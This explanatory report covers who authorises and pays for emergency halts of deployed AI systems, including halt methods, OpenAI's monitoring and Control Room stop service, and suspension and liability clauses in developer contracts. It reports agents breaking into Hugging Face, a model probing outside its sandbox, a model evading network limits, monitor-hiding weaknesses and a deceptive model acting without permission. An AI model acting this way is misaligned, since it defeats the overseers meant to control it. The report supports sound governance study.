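# Who pays for and authorises emergency halts of deployed AI systems

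## What is an emergency halt, and what does it cost?

An emergency halt stops or sharply restricts an artificial intelligence (AI) system that people are already using, at short notice, to prevent or limit harm. The system may be giving users dangerous information, attackers may have found a way around its safeguards, or it may be acting against its operator's intentions and resisting correction, which specialists call loss of control. A halt can be as small as closing one customer's account or as large as switching a model off for everyone. The company that built the system, a business customer, a public authority and a court may each have some power to bring about a halt, and whoever makes the decision does not necessarily pay for it.

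Companies have halted AI systems for years. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because its output had turned toxic, and in 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment corrections* that neither system had been available long enough for other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw systems once other products depend on them. In June 2026, following a US government order, Anthropic withdrew a far more capable model, Claude Fable 5, three days after its public release, and did not restore it worldwide until 1 July (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

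### From the developer to the end user

Most people never hold a copy of the AI model they use. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model, producing a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. The developer keeps that file and runs the model in data centres, either its own or those of a cloud host such as Amazon Web Services. Other firms send requests to the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API). A firm that builds the model into its own product or operations is called a deployer. The end user, perhaps an employee or customer of the deployer, may not know which model the service uses.

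A halt is possible because every request passes through machines that the developer or the host controls. The developer can therefore refuse requests from one account, or from all of them, without changing anything on the customer's side. The deployer can disconnect its own product without affecting anyone else's. The host may be able to shut the model down entirely, though O'Brien and colleagues caution that contracts or technical permissions may limit this. They think only the developer can impose finer restrictions on what a model does.

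Agents are more complicated to halt because they combine a model with a program that acts on the model's output by sending messages, moving money or changing files. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, stresses the difference between the two parts. A model asked to send an email produces only a request, and the program that holds the account then sends the email. He lists six places where someone can interrupt such a system, and a halt at any one of them is partial.

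| Where the halt takes place | Who usually controls it | What the halt does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| The program's access to tools and services | Deployer | The program, which may retry or use another route |
| The server that runs the program | Deployer or cloud host | The model, which still serves other customers; a copy of the program started elsewhere |
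| The servers that run the model | Developer | The program, with some actions already under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in operation, since export controls govern only their acquisition |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Effects outside the data centre; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

None of these halts can recall a message, reverse a payment or restore a record that the agent has already changed. The list is also incomplete, because someone could have intervened elsewhere in at least one incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were being tested and were not in commercial use, communicated through a shared store of software components, where they could have been interrupted. About 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion from its own side without knowing where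 it came from.

All this assumes that the developer still controls the weights. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, so the developer can't stop its use by closing accounts or switching off servers. A theft or leak of the weights has the same effect. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the restrictions they propose are largely unenforceable for models with published weights. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, likewise judge that preventing use becomes very challenging once weights reach the public or malicious actors. Cloud hosts still have some leverage, because large models need many specialised chips and most of those are in commercial data centres. A host can shut down the copies on its own machines, much as web hosts take down sites that sell illegal drugs,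 but it can't remove copies held elsewhere.

### Halt methods, from mildest to most severe

O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, introduced the idea of "deployment corrections", restrictions that a developer places on a model after release when earlier checks have missed a danger. They sorted these restrictions into five groups, drawing much of the list from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, and adapted the surrounding procedure from incident response in cybersecurity. The term has since appeared in the title of the main section of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress that has not become law.

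The first measures limit who can use the system. The developer can block particular people, groups or internet addresses. It can also keep an allowlist of approved customers, who retain access when everyone else loses it. The list might include a hospital or an electricity company.

Limits on frequency leave everyone connected but slow the system down. The developer caps prompts per hour, the model's calls to other software, or the number of users or applications it will serve. These caps are suited to harms that depend on volume, such as mass production of misinformation, but do little against a danger that a single answer can create.

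Capability limits restrict what the model can do or output. A filter can catch outputs that look like malicious code or the genome of a virus. The developer can reduce the amount of text the model handles at once, stop letting customers retrain it for special tasks, or prevent it from setting itself new sub-goals. Further training can steer a model away from dangerous answers, although O'Brien and colleagues note that one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does not remove the underlying capability.

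A developer can limit a model's uses by banning particular applications, especially those in which a failure would do serious damage, or by cutting the model off from tools such as web browsing. The developer can also replace the general model with a narrower version. A ban works only if the developer knows who its customers are and what they do with the model.

Full shutdown takes the model off the market. In stronger forms, the developer or host disconnects power to the machines running it, destroys the model, or bars its return until independent reviewers approve. A developer can reduce the disruption to customers by returning them to an earlier version, but this helps only if that version does not have the same fault. If the developer is unsure, it may have to withdraw the earlier version too.

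The order is rough. An allowlist belongs to the mildest group, but a very short one cuts off almost everybody. Shortening the text a model can handle is more disruptive than it sounds, because every prompt over the new limit fails, and so does any product built on long prompts. Developers can also combine methods, for example by restricting a capability for the public while keeping it for outside auditors.

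A mild method is not always available or safe. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, attackers use a leaked rival model to defeat a company's filters. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but the same attackers could break into those accounts, so it shuts the model down completely. A narrow halt can also become a general one if nobody has built the method for it beforehand. When the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, the company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

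Some halts must happen too quickly for people to meet and approve them. For example, a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen has to work before the text reaches the user. A developer can therefore adopt a pre-approved halt method, which named people or automatic monitors may use under stated conditions without asking permission each time.

### Ability, authority, duty and payment

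An emergency halt raises four separate questions: whether anyone has the technical ability to halt the system, who has the authority to decide on a halt, whether that person has a duty to act, and who has a duty to pay for the consequences. The phrase "kill switch" obscures these distinctions because it suggests a single button controlled by a single person.

The ability to halt an AI system and the authority to do so often do not go together. Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different laboratories had coded independently under rules fixed in advance. He found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores mostly lacked a person with clear legal authority to intervene, though somebody could have done so. For vehicles, robots and other systems that act physically or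 autonomously, the technical capacity was mostly missing. These results rest on the models' judgements about what might have happened, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact share.

A person may have the ability and authority to halt a system without being obliged to do so. The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to suspend use when they have reason to consider that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Perez, however, the Act does not specify what evidence should justify a suspension or when operation may resume. Aviation is an imperfect comparison, but it suggests that even a clear duty may not be enough. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although they had the ability and authority to abandon them all and the rules required it.

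Payment gets the least attention of the four. Perez's own scheme covers ability, authority, the evidence that justifies a halt and whose knowledge counts. It discusses money mainly as liability for a halt that fails or was wrongful. He also observes that the party profiting from continued operation may lack an incentive to interrupt it. The duty to pay therefore affects the other three, because a firm that expects to bear the whole loss has a reason to build fewer halt methods, reserve the decision for senior people and wait for more evidence.

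### What a halt costs

Readiness cost is the cost of building, staffing and testing the ability to halt, which a firm pays even if no halt ever occurs. For a developer, it includes monitoring software, a team on duty around the clock, a written response plan and regular training. Deployers have readiness costs too, because they need a fallback: an earlier model, a rival model, older software or people who can do the work by hand. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require fallbacks wherever an interruption could endanger safety, but they concede that some deployers will ignore the requirement or meet it badly.

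Once a halt begins, the developer loses revenue and may owe refunds or service credits. Some customers will move permanently to a competitor, possibly a less cautious one whose model has the same fault. Others may sue if their contracts did not reserve the developer's right to withdraw the model. This account is an argument, supported in places by research on product recalls in other industries, rather than a measurement of what AI halts have cost.

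Deployers and their customers also suffer losses when a system is halted, because applications stop working, staff fall back on slower methods and orders go unfilled. O'Brien and colleagues think that in certain industries a shutdown could lead to loss of life or significant economic harm. The harm also depends on how the system is stopped. Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because an abrupt stop can cause the release they were trying to prevent. Perez finds that order matters for agents too, because a halted agent leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, and someone has to close each of these in turn.

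Engineers then have to find the cause, fix it and check that the fix has not created a new fault before restarting the system. O'Brien and colleagues recommend outside testers and an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. They also warn that contracts promising a minimum level of availability can pressure a developer to restart too soon. Before restoring access to Fable 5 in stages, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the known way around the model's safeguards.

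Finally, a halt may turn out to have been unnecessary, in which case the developer, the deployers and their customers bear the same losses without avoiding any harm. A developer can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before it acts, but it will then miss some real emergencies or respond to them late. It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether a halt was necessary, because a successful halt prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed.

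### A three-day halt at a bank

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to screen outgoing payments for fraud. The model's developer runs it on servers rented from a cloud host. On Monday morning the developer learns that criminals have found wording that gets fraudulent transfers past the model when they put it in a payment's reference line. The developer suspends the model for all customers and restores it on Thursday.

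The developer loses three days of fees from the bank and every other customer. It also pays engineers and outside testers, and may owe credits under its contracts. The cloud host loses income if the developer pays by use. If the developer rents capacity at a fixed price, the host loses nothing and the developer pays for idle machines.

The bank can hold the payments until staff have checked them by hand, or let them through with weaker checks. If it holds them, it pays overtime and its customers wait. A supplier does not ship to a small manufacturer because the money has not arrived, a family misses the date for completing a house purchase, and some employees of the bank's business clients receive their wages late. If it lets them through, the delays are shorter but more fraud succeeds, and the victims bear the loss unless the bank has to reimburse them. Either way, the bank handles complaints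 and may have to explain itself to its supervisor. On Thursday it still has to test the restored model and work through the backlog.

Much depends on whether, long before Monday, the bank chose to keep its old screening software running and its staff in practice. If it did, it has paid for them every year, and the halt mainly slows its work. If it gave these up to save money, part of the resulting loss now falls on the manufacturer, the family and the employees, none of whom has a contract with the developer. The three days are lost even if the engineers find on Wednesday that the form of words never worked and that the alarm came from a faulty test.

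## Who can halt a model inside the company that runs it?

When a developer suspends its model, as in the bank example, several people inside the company may have a claim to the decision. On-call engineers can stop the machines. A security team can isolate a system it believes attackers have entered. Executives approve a model's release and can presumably withdraw it, and a board may be able to overrule them. At OpenAI, a monitoring program can now trigger a halt too, at least for research. Much of the public detail about these arrangements comes from OpenAI, which has had to explain itself repeatedly since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

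### Committees and response teams

OpenAI's standing rules deal more with releasing models than with withdrawing them. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a group of senior safety staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the original framework, leadership made the decisions and the board had the right to reverse them. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed this right but asked how anyone could ensure that the board would be kept informed and that the override would work in practice.

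OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan for emergencies. A warning may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then judge how severe the incident is and notify the appropriate teams, and response teams investigate and, if necessary, contain it. OpenAI lists the posts whose holders may propose amendments to the framework, including the Head of Preparedness and the General Counsel, but it names no person or post with authority to halt a deployed model. The response teams must have some such power, since they could hardly contain an incident without it. It is unclear whether they could withdraw a flagship product without first asking an executive.

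Other developers' policies also focus on senior decision-makers. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model. The policy also committed the company to internal procedures, with exercises, for restricting access to a deployed model in a safety emergency. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council were to approve a response plan when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. These provisions establish who assesses risks that the company has time to discuss.

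### From an alert to a stop

OpenAI is much more precise about its research systems. It described the process to members of Congress in a letter of 2 September 2026, but The Next Web (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had already made it public. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 26 August, describes the process, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published eight days earlier, describes part of it.

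Monitoring begins with small classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a fragment of text. When a classifier finds something suspicious, it passes the case to larger automated investigators that cost more to run. These examine the model's written reasoning, tool use and sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging worrying activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

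The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Paged staff do not have to show that the model is dangerous, and OpenAI mentions no executive whose consent they need. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they may also end the experiments concerned, which is a pre-approved halt method.

*The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) notes that the 30-minute limit covers only checking the alert, and that OpenAI had given no total time from the first alert to a stopped agent. OpenAI's two targets add up to about an hour before anyone has to act. The agents in the July intrusion worked faster than that. On 11 July a Hugging Face server opened a file that they had rigged to expose the server's secrets, and 26 minutes later working credentials were on the agents' shared message board.

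OpenAI wants "tiered responses" that depend on how severe the model's behaviour is. For training runs, it is setting separate thresholds for immediate containment, for correction while training continues, and for correction before the next run. In August, it was also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page. Its stated goal for severe problems is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures".

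The July intrusion explains the interest in written rules. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the May finding was. Their staff rebuilt the affected service, evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July. The company calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it refined those monitors using knowledge of the incident.

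### Who approves an automatic stop, and who can reverse it?

By November 2026 OpenAI had built part of the automatic procedure, a service called Control Room. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, every research job registers with the service and receives an identifier. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks that the job still has permission. After a researcher or a monitoring system orders a stop, the software starts refusing the job's requests within 35 seconds. The stop isn't immediate because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. It works even if the research program keeps running, since the program can get no more output from the model.

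A fault or an attack that disables Control Room also blocks all requests from frontier research jobs until the service recovers, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. 日本時事新聞's Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet.

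People decide in advance what an automatic stop's monitor looks for, how certain it must be and which jobs it may stop. In August OpenAI still had to clarify who owned decisions such as pausing activity, isolating systems and "approving restoration", according to its technical report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Executives probably approve the rules for automatic stops on the group's advice, but this is an inference from the general structure.

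Deciding who can restart a job after the monitor stops it is a different problem. The researchers running the job know the most about it, but they also have the strongest interest in deciding that the alert was false. If they can restart it themselves, the stop may be only a short interruption. But if a committee must approve every restart, each false alarm delays work by days, and staff will press for a less sensitive monitor. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were mistaken, so outsiders cannot tell which problem is greater.

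OpenAI has also started to require approval before some jobs begin. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Control Room already requires an approved safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, for jobs in which a model acts as an agent. Whoever approves these documents can prevent a job from running by withholding approval.

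All this relies on monitors the model cannot evade. In October 2026 the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

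Control Room applies to research. OpenAI now monitors most external deployments as well, but the 35-second stop is for its own experiments, where a false alarm delays the company's work without affecting customers.

### The halts of 2026

The same is true of the halts that OpenAI imposed on itself in 2026. In the case closest to halting a system in everyday use, OpenAI disclosed in July that it had suspended internal use of a model that could pursue a task over long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Since the users were OpenAI's own staff, the company could suspend the model without breaking a promise to a customer.

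The Hugging Face intrusion led to two broader halts. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more restricted way to execute code "fairly quickly" and then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it reported on the incident on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said it was also slowing down because of preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework.

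In its two August posts, OpenAI attributes these decisions to the company as a whole. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended them in an interview with TIME, saying that they did not rest on a single incident. OpenAI may have had less choice than this implies. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that experts thought the models involved might already have crossed into a risk category for which the company's own policy required a temporary halt. If they were right, OpenAI had a duty to stop under its policy, but the company itself judged whether that duty applied.

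The costs are only partly public. OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a sum. Experts consulted for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that investigating the intrusion took $4 million to $15 million worth of computing, excluding the pause itself. OpenAI also has the cost of staying ready, and estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it covers.

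OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after its monitor detected that a research model had exploited a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It also stopped their "inference with tool-use", which means running the models with the ability to operate other software. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by The Verge, advised businesses that depend on OpenAI's models to expect capacity freezes and to have another provider ready.

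OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended that pause on 1 October, after 11 days. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says it restarted reinforcement learning and "internal inference". The word "internal" suggests that the pause had not covered the service sold to customers. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

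In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision separate from the pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained to the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reproduces her remarks. OpenAI gave up any revenue from the release, but it hoped to reuse the underlying model, and no customer had yet built anything on it.

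No developer in these cases voluntarily withdrew a frontier model that paying customers already relied on. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from its customers, but under a government order.

### Pausing when competitors do not

A company that halts alone may fall behind its rivals. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to address this concern. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under version 3.0 Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

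Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he found it understandable but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

The change applies to developing new models, and Anthropic can still suspend one already in use. But the same reasoning extends to deployed models, since customers who lose a service can move to a less cautious competitor. The argument is much stronger for a pause of many months than for a halt of a few hours. The change also makes the duty to pause depend on the company's own judgement of its market position. A developer that has fallen behind has the most to lose by stopping, even if its safeguards are worse than the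 leader's. In September thezvi argued that Anthropic, whose newest model was then clearly ahead, was in a position to hold back its next major releases.

OpenAI paused on its own twice and later asked for common rules. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said that pausing training and evaluation had hurt it competitively and that a developer pausing alone could fall behind. It proposed that all developers be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards at agreed thresholds, but did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

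### The revenue at stake

Nobody has published what a day without a frontier model would cost its developer, but the developer's revenue gives a rough ceiling. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is about $178 million a day, or $7.4 million an hour.

That figure covers all of Anthropic's models and products. Halting one model would cost less, particularly if customers could switch to another Anthropic model. Revenue from monthly subscriptions would not stop immediately, and the company would save some of the expense of running the model. But refunds and customers who never return could push the eventual loss above the daily figure. An annual rate also projects recent sales over a whole year, so it may overstate or understate revenue on a particular day.

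Even so, the figure gives a sense of how much revenue would be at risk if OpenAI's research rule were applied to a commercial service. If engineers at a company of Anthropic's size stopped every model and took half an hour to discover that the alert was false, the interruption would affect about $3.7 million of revenue. A complete commercial halt as long as OpenAI's September pause would affect nearly $2 billion. An on-call engineer may reasonably hesitate to risk such sums without an executive's approval, and executives have reason to keep that decision for themselves.

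## What do business customers lose in a halt, and can they recover it?

Both developers and their business customers lose revenue in a halt. A business that sells through an AI system can lose far more in sales than it pays for the model, and under standard contracts it recovers almost none of that loss. In these contracts, developers reserve broad rights to suspend their services and exclude liability for the losses that a suspension usually causes. Large buyers can negotiate better terms, but even the US government has obtained only modest improvements from OpenAI.

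### The right to suspend

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow it to cut off some or all of a customer's access when it reasonably believes that its services are at risk or under attack. It may also do so when the customer breaks its rules, when the law prohibits the service, or when serving the customer would become materially more expensive. Anthropic may suspend its customers if a supplier it depends on, such as a cloud host, stops serving it.

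An attack like the one in the bank example probably falls within these terms. A model that endangers outsiders without anyone attacking it fits less clearly, because the clause refers to risks to the services themselves. The clause requires reasonable belief, so Anthropic is not in breach if it halts service over a false alarm but had good grounds for concern at the time.

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 lets the company suspend service on three grounds: a legal requirement, a breach by the customer, and a "Security Emergency". It defines the last as use by the customer or its users that could reasonably lead to a security risk, a credible risk of harm, an infringement of someone's rights or legal liability. The definition does not mention a model that misbehaves on its own. OpenAI could still argue that any use of a dangerous model creates a credible risk of harm. If an arbitrator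 disagreed, the company would need another justification for the suspension, such as its right to update its services.

OpenAI has since replaced this agreement with a version dated 1 January 2026. Passages quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, show that the new version still excludes indirect losses and makes fees non-refundable in most cases. The site's machine-written summary describes the third ground for suspension as a need to prevent harm. OpenAI may have widened that ground, or the summary may be imprecise.

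Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic guarantees customers a warning before a halt. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to notify them beforehand, but it may act without notice where necessary. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice, but it doesn't commit to giving it in advance. An emergency may leave no time for a warning, and a warning could also reach the people misusing the model.

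OpenAI does promise to keep an emergency suspension narrow. If one person on a customer's account causes the problem, OpenAI may ask the customer to close that person's account, and may act itself if the customer is slow. It also promises to help restore access promptly once the customer has fixed the problem, which again assumes that the customer caused it.

### What the customer can claim

Anthropic accepts no liability for any loss that a suspension causes, including lost profits. If that exclusion failed, a general limit on liability would still rule out claims for lost revenue, lost business and the cost of buying a substitute, so a customer could not recover what it spent on a rival model during the halt. Anthropic's liability for any other loss is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

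OpenAI's general liability limits have much the same effect. They exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, and cap its total liability at the customer's payments over the previous 12 months. Neither limit applies if OpenAI was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct, but a customer would struggle to show either after a cautious halt. According to another machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, Google Cloud excludes lost revenue and caps its liability at 12 months' fees or $25,000, whichever is greater.

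Some customers can claim service credits, which reduce later bills when a service misses a promised standard. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* sets a monthly uptime target of 99.5% for designated models, which allows about 3.6 hours of downtime in 30 days. OpenAI offers 99.9% uptime to enterprise customers who buy capacity in advance through its Scale Tier, which allows about 43 minutes. A three-day halt would miss both targets, but an agreement may exclude suspensions that the contract permits. Anthropic's commercial terms provide no credits for outages.

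A developer that slows its service instead of stopping it may break a promise about response times. OpenAI may give credits for this under some enterprise agreements, but it makes no promise about response times for the fast mode of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

A deployer may also have paid in advance for guaranteed capacity on a model that OpenAI then withdraws. Scale Tier capacity applies to one fixed version of a model, for at least 30 days at a time. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*, a similar offer for newer models, also ties the purchase to a specific model.

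Claims are awkward to pursue. Anthropic and OpenAI both rule out class actions and require customers to use arbitration, a private alternative to court. OpenAI also expects the parties to spend up to 60 days trying to settle informally, and whoever starts the arbitration after that pays the filing fees. A small deployer could easily spend more on its claim than it stood to recover.

The deployer's customers have no rights under OpenAI's agreement. If one of them sues OpenAI over the deployer's application, the deployer must defend OpenAI and cover any damages. The 12-month cap does not limit this obligation.

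Federal agencies have somewhat better terms. In April 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, approved a version of the agreement under which OpenAI may suspend access only for as long as reasonably necessary. If OpenAI discontinues a service, the agency gets back the unused part of its fees. Agencies do not have to cover OpenAI against other people's claims, and material reductions in the service take effect for them only with their consent. That consent requirement could be a problem in an emergency, because OpenAI might need consent to disable a single dangerous capability unless the suspension clause also covers partial limits. The exclusion of lost profits and the 12-month cap remain, although the cap no longer applies to fraud, or to injury or death caused by negligence.

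### A $2 million loss

Suppose an online retailer pays $100,000 a month for a model that advises shoppers and takes their orders, and loses $2 million when the developer suspends the model for three days. Both figures are invented. After a year at that rate, the retailer has paid $1.2 million in fees. Three days' fees are about $10,000.

| Terms | If the contract permits the halt | Ceiling if the halt breaches the contract |
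|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nothing, though the retailer avoids about $10,000 in usage fees | $1.2 million, excluding lost sales and the cost of a substitute |
| OpenAI, standard | Nothing, and any minimum spending commitment remains due; a credit is possible with Scale Tier | $1.2 million, excluding lost profits and other indirect losses |
| OpenAI, federal | Nothing for a suspension; unused fees if OpenAI discontinues the service | $1.2 million, with the same exclusions |
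| Google Cloud | A credit, if the halt counts as downtime | $1.2 million, excluding lost revenue |

The retailer would probably recover much less than $1.2 million even if it proved a breach, because most of its loss is missed sales. It might recover slightly more from OpenAI if it had paid for a rival model during the halt, since OpenAI does not list the cost of a substitute among the losses it excludes. Even a service credit equal to a full month's fees would return only $100,000, or 5% of the loss.

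### When a government orders the halt

A developer is better protected against customers' claims when a government orders the halt. Anthropic may suspend a customer, or end the contract immediately, if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from serving that customer. OpenAI may suspend access when the law requires it, and its agreement excuses failures caused by events beyond its reasonable control, including "governmental action". A customer might argue that an order was within OpenAI's control if the company's own safety failure led to it.

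That excuse does not cover payments, so a deployer that has committed to a minimum spend appears to owe the full amount even while the government keeps the service switched off.

The order that led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic halted the model for everyone. An American firm with only American users could argue that no law prevented Anthropic from serving it. Anthropic could answer that it reasonably believed the law did, because it had no way to check nationality. Even if the firm won, it would gain little, because the terms would still exclude its lost profits and revenue.

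### How a deployer halts its own use

A deployer can act without waiting for the developer. It can switch off its own application, which shuts out users but may leave scheduled jobs running. It can also revoke the credentials its software uses to reach the model, but every program that shares those credentials then loses access, including programs unrelated to the problem.

Agents take more work to halt because they often hold separate credentials for email, payments or databases, and the deployer has to revoke those too to stop actions already under way. Alternatively, the deployer can keep its service open and redirect requests to a fallback.

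A deployer can stop using an AI system without anyone's permission, and the EU AI Act may require it to suspend a high-risk system. If it pays by use, its model fees stop when it stops sending requests, but it still owes any minimum commitment.

Many firms have not practised shutting down an AI agent. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells data security software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The 79% also includes firms that have a shutdown method but haven't tested it, and some of those methods may work.

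### The price of a fallback

Deployers recover so little under their contracts that a fallback is their main protection. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests a redundant system that can switch to another model immediately. *First Take*, from the consultancy Gartner, warns that software written for one supplier's API will fail as soon as that supplier goes offline. It recommends placing a proxy, a program that relays requests, between the deployer's software and the models. The deployer can then redirect requests to a second supplier or to an open model on its own servers. Gartner considers disruption to suppliers' models highly probable, but this is the opinion of a firm that sells advice on the subject.

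The cost of a backup model depends on how quickly it must take over. Usage fees may be low while the model is idle, so much of the cost is engineering. Staff have to adapt the instructions they wrote for the first model, compare the two models on real tasks, and repeat the work when either developer releases a new version. Lawyers and security staff also have to approve the second supplier. If many firms switch to the same supplier at once, it may run short of capacity, so a deployer that wants guaranteed access has to reserve capacity it may never use.

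A manual process doesn't depend on another model, but it requires people who still know how to do the work. A bank that normally screens thousands of payments automatically would have to keep enough trained staff available, or accept that it could process only the most urgent payments during a halt. Those employees would also have to take time from other work to practise.

These arrangements have no standard price, but a deployer can estimate what a fallback is worth. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the retailer expects one three-day halt every five years and that a fallback would prevent three-quarters of the $2 million loss. The fallback would save $1.5 million per halt, or an average of $300,000 a year, so the retailer could justify spending up to $300,000 a year on it. If such halts came once every 20 years, that limit would fall to $75,000. Too few frontier models have been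 withdrawn to know which frequency is more realistic. A fallback is worth more if we count its use during ordinary outages. But the calculation leaves out losses to the retailer's suppliers and customers, so a fallback that would benefit everyone may still look too expensive to the firm paying for it.

An open model running on the deployer's own servers stays available when commercial services stop, but switching to it defeats the purpose of the halt if it has the same dangerous fault.

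Smaller firms are more exposed to all of this. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, told ITPro that large companies can afford a wider range of models, while smaller ones will probably depend on the same few frontier models. He also runs a security vendor, but the economics support his claim, since testing a second model costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one and the small firm has less revenue to cover it. Small firms are also less likely to qualify for an enterprise agreement or to have the bargaining power to change standard terms. The standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI cap the provider's liability to a firm that has paid $1,000 a month for a year at $12,000, however much business the firm loses.

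### Halt clauses in customer contracts

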